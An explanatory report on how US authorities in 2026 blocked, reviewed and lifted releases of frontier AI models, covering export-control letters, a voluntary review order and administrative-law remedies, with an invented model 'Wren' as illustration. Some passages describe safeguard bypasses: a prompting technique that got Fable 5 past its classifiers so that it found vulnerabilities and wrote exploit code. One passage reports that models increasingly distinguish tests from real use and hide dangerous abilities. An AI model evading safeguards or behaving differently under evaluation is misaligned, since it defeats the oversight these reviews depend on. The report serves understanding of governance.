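# Government Blocks on Frontier AI Model Releases, and How They Can Be Lifted, Overridden or Avoided

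## What it means to block a model release

A government blocks an AI model release when it stops, delays or narrows the release, whether by refusing permission or by ordering a halt. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company that built it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

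These blocks concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Such models can write, program, answer questions and do much else. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that the term is a moving benchmark, because a model at the frontier today will be ordinary next year. Laws need a firmer definition, so legislators base it on the computing power used in training, on cost, or on what the model can do in tests.

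### Weights, hosted access and open release

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on huge quantities of examples and gradually adjusts the weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to use it through someone who can.

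*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from a model that outsiders cannot use at all to one whose weights, training data and code are all free to download. Three of the levels are forms of hosted access, in which the public uses the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests) while the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download. People often call such models "open source", though most developers don't release the training code and data.

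With hosted access, every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can close an account, add a filter, fix a flaw for all users at once or turn the model off. OpenAI gave this as a reason for offering one of its early models only through an API, because the company could still adjust access if harmful uses turned up.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it, according to a 2024 report by the NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department. Sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face, can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think that this deters many casual wrongdoers. A determined one will find another copy and can then remove the model's safeguards with some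 further training. The largest models tend to run in commercial data centres, the NTIA noted, so authorities at least have a company to which they can send a legal demand. Even so, nobody can recall every copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse an open release.

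According to the commentary *Responsibility follows control*, blocking an open-weight model means preventing the developer from publishing the weights, while blocking a closed model can mean preventing the provider from offering access. A government can block access to a closed model at any time, but blocking an open-weight model is mostly ineffective once the weights are published.

### Who has to move first

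Governments can control releases in three main ways, which differ in who must act first and in what follows if the authority does nothing.

| | Who acts first | If the authority stays silent | Who has to make the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice or testing without a veto | The developer | The release goes ahead | Nobody |
| Pre-deployment approval (licensing) | The developer | The model stays unreleased, unless the law treats silence as consent | The developer, that the model is safe enough |
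| Emergency order | The authority | The model stays available | The authority, that the danger justifies a halt |

Testing without a veto gives a government information about a model and time to prepare for its release. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, proposed a voluntary version for the United States. Developers would give a new model to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, two or three weeks before general release. If the testers found a serious hacking ability, they would alert the federal cybersecurity agency, which could help exposed organisations prepare, but they could not block the release. Ball and Frazier favoured this scheme partly because they doubted that the president had legal power to compel vetting. Its weakness is that the government may also hold an emergency power to shut a model down, which would make its requests hard for developers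 to decline. The Center for American Progress argues that US practice in 2026 had effectively become licensing for this reason.

Under pre-deployment approval, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a system in which companies would have to demonstrate safety through extensive testing and analysis. They could need approval to train a model, publish its weights or open API access. The paper draws on three precedents: aviation, where the US regulator certifies an aircraft's design and then separately its manufacture; medicines, where a drug passes through several stages of trials before review; and nuclear power, where a reactor needs a construction permit and an operating licence. US federal law has not adopted such a system for AI.

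When a release needs approval, an authority with too few staff can hold back a model as effectively as a hostile one, without ever deciding anything. Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires agencies to rule on licence applications "within a reasonable time", and a court can compel a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but neither rule sets a number of days. A legislature can go further and provide that an application succeeds automatically after a deadline. Bills on frontier AI differ on whether to do this. With such a clause, an authority that does nothing has no more effect than it would under a notice rule.

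An emergency order applies only to a model that has alarmed someone, so it leaves most developers alone, but it is disruptive. Transformer criticised the June order because it came after customers had begun to rely on the models and because there was no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. If officials do nothing after issuing an order, the model stays off, whereas before the order it would have kept running. The developer is then in much the same position as a company waiting for a licence.

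A country can have one of these powers without the others, or have a power and never use it. The index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore scores approval, licensing or filing rules separately from actual suspensions, withdrawals or restrictions since 2024. However, it groups filing with licensing, which hides an important difference, since a developer may be free to release a model once it has filed but has to wait if it has applied for a licence.

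### One block, step by step

A block has six steps: trigger, decision, notice, effect, review and end. Suppose, for illustration, that a US company called Ashgrove opens hosted access to a frontier model, Wren, on 1 March. Wren needs no licence, but a fictional statute allows a federal agency to halt any model that poses a grave danger to public safety.

The trigger comes on 9 March, when outside researchers find a way of phrasing requests that gets past Wren's safeguards. Wren then finds exploitable flaws in the software that hospitals use. (Under an approval rule, the trigger would have been Ashgrove's own application, weeks earlier.)

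The decision takes three days. Agency staff reproduce the finding and compare it with the test in the statute, and the head of the agency signs an order. The explanation they write in those three days will matter because a court judges an agency's action only on the reasons the agency itself gave.

Ashgrove receives notice on the evening of 12 March, in a letter that specifies the model, the conduct that must stop and the hour by which it must end. A US agency must ordinarily give a licensee written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before withdrawing a licence. The U.S. Code makes exceptions for wilful misconduct and for cases where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", and an agency worried about hospitals would surely rely on the second. The rule may not protect Ashgrove anyway, because it covers licensees and Ashgrove's model never needed a licence.

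Ashgrove immediately turns Wren off for everyone, including hospital security teams that were using it to find and fix the same flaws. The wording of the order determines whether Ashgrove's own engineers may keep using Wren. If the company had published the weights on 1 March, the order could have stopped it from handing out more copies, but would have done very little about the copies already on other people's machines.

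More law applies to review than to any other step. Ashgrove can ask the agency to reconsider, sue, or do both. It would sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general US statute on how federal agencies act and how courts check them. Congress can exclude particular agency powers from court review, but we assume it has not done so here.

The court will first ask whether there is a final agency action. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) gives two conditions. The act must complete the agency's decision-making, and it must settle rights or obligations or have legal consequences. The signed order clearly meets both. A telephone call on 10 March asking Ashgrove to pause Wren as a favour probably would not, and a company that agrees to such a request may have nothing to challenge. A failure to act can also count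 as agency action, which is how a licence applicant can take a stalled authority to court.

Lawsuits take months, so Ashgrove will also ask for a stay, which suspends the order while the case goes on. The agency can grant one itself if it finds that "justice so requires", under the U.S. Code, and a court can grant one to prevent irreparable injury. A stay differs from an injunction in what it acts on, as the law review essay *The Administrative Procedure Act's Stay Provision* explains: an injunction commands a person, while a stay postpones the agency's action itself. Haskell and Rahman (2025), in *Public and Administrative Law 2025*, list what the party asking has traditionally had to show:

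- that it will probably win the case
- that it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay
- that a stay will not harm third parties
- that a stay serves the public interest

Lost money alone does not count as irreparable harm, so Ashgrove's missing subscription income does not meet that test. The agency will cite the hospitals on the other points. A stay also helps a company much less under an approval rule, because suspending a refusal still leaves the applicant without permission.

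The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the U.S. Code, whoever proposes a rule or order in a formal agency hearing bears the burden, unless a statute provides otherwise. For US nuclear licensing, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Burden of proof* places it on "the applicant or the proponent of an order", so a company that wants to run a reactor must make its case, and so must an official who wants an order against one. If AI were treated the same way, this may be the most important difference between approval and emergency orders, because evidence about frontier models is so often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly learned to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. Even where the agency bears the burden in its own hearing, Ashgrove bears it when asking a court for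 a stay.

Finally, the judges will ask whether the order was "arbitrary and capricious". As the Congressional Research Service explains, they check whether the agency examined the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its decision. They do not have to agree with the decision. An order fails if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ashgrove's best argument might be that the agency did not consider a narrower remedy, such as requiring a filter for the requests in question. But courts sometimes defer heavily to agencies' scientific and technical predictions, and a finding that a model is dangerous is largely a prediction. Judges decide for themselves what the statute means, including whether it covers models like Wren at all.

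In the end they never decide it. On 2 April Ashgrove demonstrates a repair. The agency withdraws the order, which ends the block, and Wren becomes available again.

### Lifted, overridden or bypassed

Wren's block ended because the authority that imposed it lifted it. This is often the quickest way for a company to get a block removed. Ashgrove would have Wren back online but still not know whether the March order was lawful, because a court will usually dismiss a case as moot once there is no live dispute. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have dismissed cases after an agency withdrew a rule, even where the agency could in theory bring it back, though the courts must be satisfied that it will not.

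An override is a decision by another body to set the block aside. A court might have done this in Wren's case. The agency could then issue a new order with better reasons if the court faulted only its explanation, but it would need Congress to grant it the power if the court found that the statute never had. A legislature might also override a block, by passing a law or by using a special power to cancel executive decisions. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress provide for court review and a possible congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model. This kind of override differs from the better-known one in the US Constitution, by which two thirds of each house can pass a bill over the president's veto. Congress might need both, since a president might well veto a bill that cancelled an order from the president's own administration.

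An exemption, or waiver, keeps the block in place but excuses certain people or organizations from it. The agency could have let hospital security teams keep using Wren while everyone else waited.

A bypass makes the blocked capability available while the order stays in force. Suppose the agency had never lifted the order, and in November a foreign laboratory published the weights of a different model that was just as good at finding flaws in hospital software. Ashgrove would still be complying and Wren would still be off, but the public would have the capability. A rival's hosted model that the order does not name would have the same result. So would theft of Wren's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. They also estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent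 benchmarks. That lag is only a rough guide to how long blocking one model can keep a capability out of circulation, because general benchmark scores may be a poor measure of a particular dangerous skill.

Whether a bypassed block has failed depends on its purpose. An official quoted in Transformer's account of the June order wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. If the agency in the invented case wanted three weeks for hospitals to repair their software, a rival model in November comes too late to matter. But an order against Ashgrove alone could not keep the capability from the public permanently, if that was the agency's aim.

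## Voluntary government review before release in the United States

No act of Congress lets an agency halt a dangerous AI model as the invented agency halted Wren. The federal government relies instead on a voluntary review, which President Donald Trump created on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. De Mooy notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that such an order cannot put new duties on companies unless it uses a power that Congress has already granted, and this one invokes no such power.

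### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model meets the threshold to count as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), highlighted the choice of the NSA because it is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

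For a developer that takes part, the framework is supposed to work like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered. It can hardly work this out alone when the benchmark is secret, and the law firm Latham & Watkins told developers to expect to have to ask, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.
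2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the public release comes later. Press coverage often missed this distinction, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partner stage can last. If the developer agreed, a covered model could stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely.

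Trump had called off an earlier signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final order cut the earlier version's review window from 90 days to 30.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot treat section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but the disclaimer does not forbid them to restrict a model under another law, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress calls this a stark contradiction of the order. The action fit poorly with the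 order's promise of voluntary cooperation, but the text did not prohibit it.

Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company whose review took 50 days, for example, could not sue the government for exceeding the 30-day limit.

### Mythos and GPT-5.6

Officials were already intervening in releases before Trump signed the order. In early April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) noted that the company itself withheld the model from the public. Anthropic shared it with selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 more, which would have made roughly 120 in all, but it did not order the company to stop. The Next Web's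 *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials were concerned about security and computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from three other developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The labs saw a need to cooperate to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

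The request to OpenAI in June went further, because it delayed a public launch. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios's source said officials stepped in because the model's abilities were comparable to those of Mythos. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

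The voluntary framework did not yet exist. Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that companies were unsure which agency was in charge, because the White House had made the request to OpenAI while the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview of three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Partners could use the models through the company's API and its coding tool, Codex, but not in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of organisations with access at about 20. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had started with a preview at the government's request and had shared the partners' participation with the government. That wording doesn't make clear who chose the partners, but Altman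 told staff in a memo obtained by the news site The Information that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a public post. OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including people who defend computer systems. The company said it had accepted a short-term step as the best path to wider availability. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The delay was about as long as Altman had expected, since he had told staff he hoped for a wider release within a couple of weeks.

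The order does not provide for that go-ahead. Under section 3, the government may see a model early and help choose its first users, but it does not decide on the public release. With GPT-5.6, officials also had a say over the public release. Some of Trump's allies disliked this. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race.

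### Who chooses the early users

In mid-July the dispute shifted from when models could launch to which customers could use them. CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which organisations got access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously made that choice themselves, through Glasswing and a similar OpenAI scheme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) linked the change to a government programme named Gold Eagle.

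The White House denied that it approves releases. An official told Quartz (2026) that all government engagement with the labs was voluntary and that "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". This seems legally correct, since no rule required OpenAI to wait, but it poorly describes what happened in June. OpenAI had planned an open launch and, by its own public account, held a limited one because the government asked. The claims about Glasswing and Daybreak are less certain because they rest on anonymous sources.

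A bank with early access to a strong hacking model can find and repair its own weaknesses before the public gets the model, and early access might help any company gain on its competitors. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for joining them. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies still did not know how to get in. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism and gives the hypothetical example of an administration giving new models to one political party's national committee before an election while refusing the other's. Because the list is secret and has no published criteria, outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism.

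### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, but the White House has not made it public. On 4 August officials briefed a handful of companies and told them it would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

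Accounts conflict on who had seen the framework by then. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the briefing that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both could be true if the final text differed from the draft.

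Smaller developers fared worse, and they were unhappy about the secrecy, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. That would be a problem for security as well as fairness, because the government presumably gains most from seeing unexpected models early, and those may well come from companies it has not briefed.

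Three gaps in what the public knows matter most for anyone facing a block.

A developer cannot predict whether its model will be covered by the review. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay secret, but she notes that export-control rules have long combined secret assessment methods with published thresholds that companies could check their products against, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of a chip. She suggests a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know when to expect a review.

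The order provides for a period of "up to 30 days" but leaves unclear when it starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it ends. De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

**Appeal.** Nobody outside the briefings knows whether a developer can contest a designation, or who would hear the challenge.

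Little is publicly known about the completed reviews because, as CBS News reported in September, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose that a review took place. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its model Astra for review and called the process "productive". Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy. Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, so the handling of GPT-5.6 may be the best available guide to it.

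### The September Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

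It commits the companies to four layers of control. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that the companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates for these layers.

| Layer | Its job | Date set in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
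| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the team and the auditor | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines do not make the commitments enforceable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a report that still called the Accord nonbinding, and on 6 December Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, again described it as an agreement by the labs. None of the four layers gives officials a say in whether or when a company releases a model. If an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the Accord leaves the next step to the company and its board.

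The Accord did not settle the questions about the June framework either. Two weeks after the signing, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. On 4 October, Trump announced another group, the Super Intelligence Force, whose report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. On legislation, the Accord only suggests that writing the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

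### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Both the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute have called this system licensing. Thierer told Semafor that it was likely to prove more burdensome than the previous administration's approach. The argument depends on the order of events. The Commerce Department cut off public access to Anthropic's models on 12 June. Within two weeks the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a comparable model, OpenAI complied, and officials later told it to go ahead. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, but argues that the steps together do, because every developer now knows what may follow a refusal. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) likewise said that the export controls had in effect created a licensing regime that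 could reach other labs.

The argument is weakest on OpenAI's motives. Axios's source said that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. Just Security offers another explanation. The leading companies gain from a partnership with the White House because they help write the rules, borrow some of the government's authority and make it harder for new companies to compete. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own policy paper on governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Altman plainly resented a particular delay in June, but that is consistent with wanting mandatory testing.

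The public evidence is also limited to one launch that officials delayed and one expansion that they opposed. Later delays are hard to interpret, because developers also hold models back for their own reasons. OpenAI, for example, wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. When a company doesn't explain a delay, outsiders can't tell whether the government requested it.

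On balance, GPT-5.6 went through something very close to licensing, because OpenAI wanted to release the model but waited until officials agreed. Whether every frontier model now faces the same treatment is much less clear. The process was also less orderly than the word "licensing" may suggest. OpenAI was legally free to ignore the request, but it had no published standard to meet and no formal ruling to wait for, both of which a licence applicant can usually expect. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety measures, told CNN that the government's approach was ad hoc and "possibly lawless", though he thought it appropriate for a government to recall a dangerous model.

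### Refusing a request, and appealing one

Executive Order 14409 contains no penalty for refusing. The main risk to a company that declined a review, or released a model against the White House's wishes, would come from other laws, most obviously through an export-control order like the one Anthropic received. Under such an order, the company could lose a working product and the trust of customers who had built on it. De Mooy also mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over private industry, as a possible way to compel companies. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, sometimes cited as a further warning, arose from a dispute over the terms of a military contract. It is evidence of how far this administration will go against a company it has fallen out with, but not of a penalty for refusing review.

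A company that stayed out would also lose commercial advantages. One is being able to tell customers that its model has completed a government review, which De Mooy sees as one of the main incentives to take part. Another is having a say in the choice of trusted partners. The losses would probably be greatest for a large developer with foreign customers and federal contracts, while a small laboratory with neither might lose very little.

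Appeals are harder still. If Ashgrove, the invented company, agrees to an informal request to hold Wren back, it probably has nothing to challenge, and the government can say the company made its own decision, which is what the official told Quartz about releases in general. If Ashgrove refuses and releases Wren, it has no formal decision to appeal unless an agency then acts against it, which is the risk it most wants to avoid.

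A designation by the NSA director looks more promising to challenge in court, because a named official makes a definite determination about a particular model. But a covered developer has no legal duty to do anything, so a judge would probably find that the designation lacks the legal consequences that court review requires. Ashgrove could reply that in practice the designation brings heavy pressure to delay. To prove that the NSA was wrong, though, it would need its model's results on a classified test. An organisation that wanted early access and didn't get it would have an even weaker case, because there are no published criteria that it could accuse officials of misapplying.

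De Mooy proposes requiring officials to end each review with one of a fixed set of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of set length, or a restriction under a named legal power. The developer would get written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to a different authority. The administration has not said whether its framework contains anything similar. These changes would also make the review look more like the licensing that the order disclaims, because developers would find it hard to ignore a ruling formal enough to appeal.

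## The export-control order that took two models offline

The 12 June 2026 order against Anthropic was based on export-control law, not Executive Order 14409. It required a licence before any foreign national could use the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the order 18 days later, after private negotiations and a change to Fable 5's safeguards. No court had ruled by then on whether the order was lawful.

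### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are one model with two sets of safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

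The government had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

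The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order applied even to some of Anthropic's own researchers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*.

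The order still allowed Americans to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off access for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems also lost access. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the move "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

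### Two accounts of the cause

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was.

The official version came mainly from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, in a post on X the next day. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Officials then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable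 5 jailbreak*. Sacks compared what the bypass unlocked to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Transformer cited an unnamed official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to every bypass, so a rule that recalled a model over a narrow bypass would stop all new releases. On 30 June it reported test results showing that many weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its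 own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that a bypass existed, and a company that thought it was trivial might well have declined to withdraw its main product over it. Anthropic has published much better evidence on severity, because it named the models it tested and outsiders can try them. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they show only that these particular vulnerabilities were easy to find. The technique might still have found something worse in other software.

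The government has published no technical evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI carried out that evaluation. Neither of Anthropic's two statements mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model, so they neither confirm nor contradict Sacks's allegation that the company refused.

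Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models of comparable ability, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used the occasion to celebrate the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were not concerned only with Anthropic, though this was a request rather than an order.

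Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to a second worry, that an organisation tied to China had gained access to Mythos. Semafor later reported that the worry was about an Anthropic partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. A better filter on Fable 5 would not address this worry, which may be why the two models were restored in different ways.

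### How an is-informed letter works

Ordinary export controls rely on a public list. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that Kessler runs, publishes which categories of goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations. An exporter looks up its product and applies if necessary. The full set of rules is called the Export Administration Regulations.

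An is-informed letter lets the bureau require a licence without using the list. The bureau decides that certain exports by a company carry a particular kind of risk and writes to the company, which then needs a licence that its competitors do not. The bureau doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. According to Rozenshtein, it had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

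One department can also impose the licence requirement by letter on its own, whereas a company that applies for a licence normally has to satisfy several. Kessler told the committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, don't have to sign off on an is-informed letter, and that no interagency review took place in Anthropic's case.

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence. But under one of the rules he cited, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials review applications with a "presumption of denial". The letter also required an "individually-validated" licence, and it is hard to see how a company could seek individual approval for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The licence requirement was therefore effectively a ban on Fable 5, and the realistic remedy was to persuade Lutnick to withdraw it.

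A government can send such a letter quickly, while a public rule can take months to write. It also may not want to publicly describe a dangerous flaw it has just learned of in a model. But other companies can't see what standard the recipient failed to meet. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all.

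### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out both provisions.

Section 4817 covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power under this section before. The power seems at first to fit well, because the U.S. Code lets the secretary impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what an is-informed letter does.

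The same sentence of the statute lets the secretary control only technology that the government has already identified through a separate interagency process, which the president must establish and lead and which must include a period for public comment. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A month later Kessler told the committee that is-informed letters need no interagency review. That may be true of such letters in general, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the review here belongs to an earlier step, the identification of the technology. Commerce could argue that Congress allowed "interim" controls because it wanted fast action, but the text places those controls after the identification. Unless the department can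 point to an earlier finding that covers models like Fable 5, this ground looks weak.

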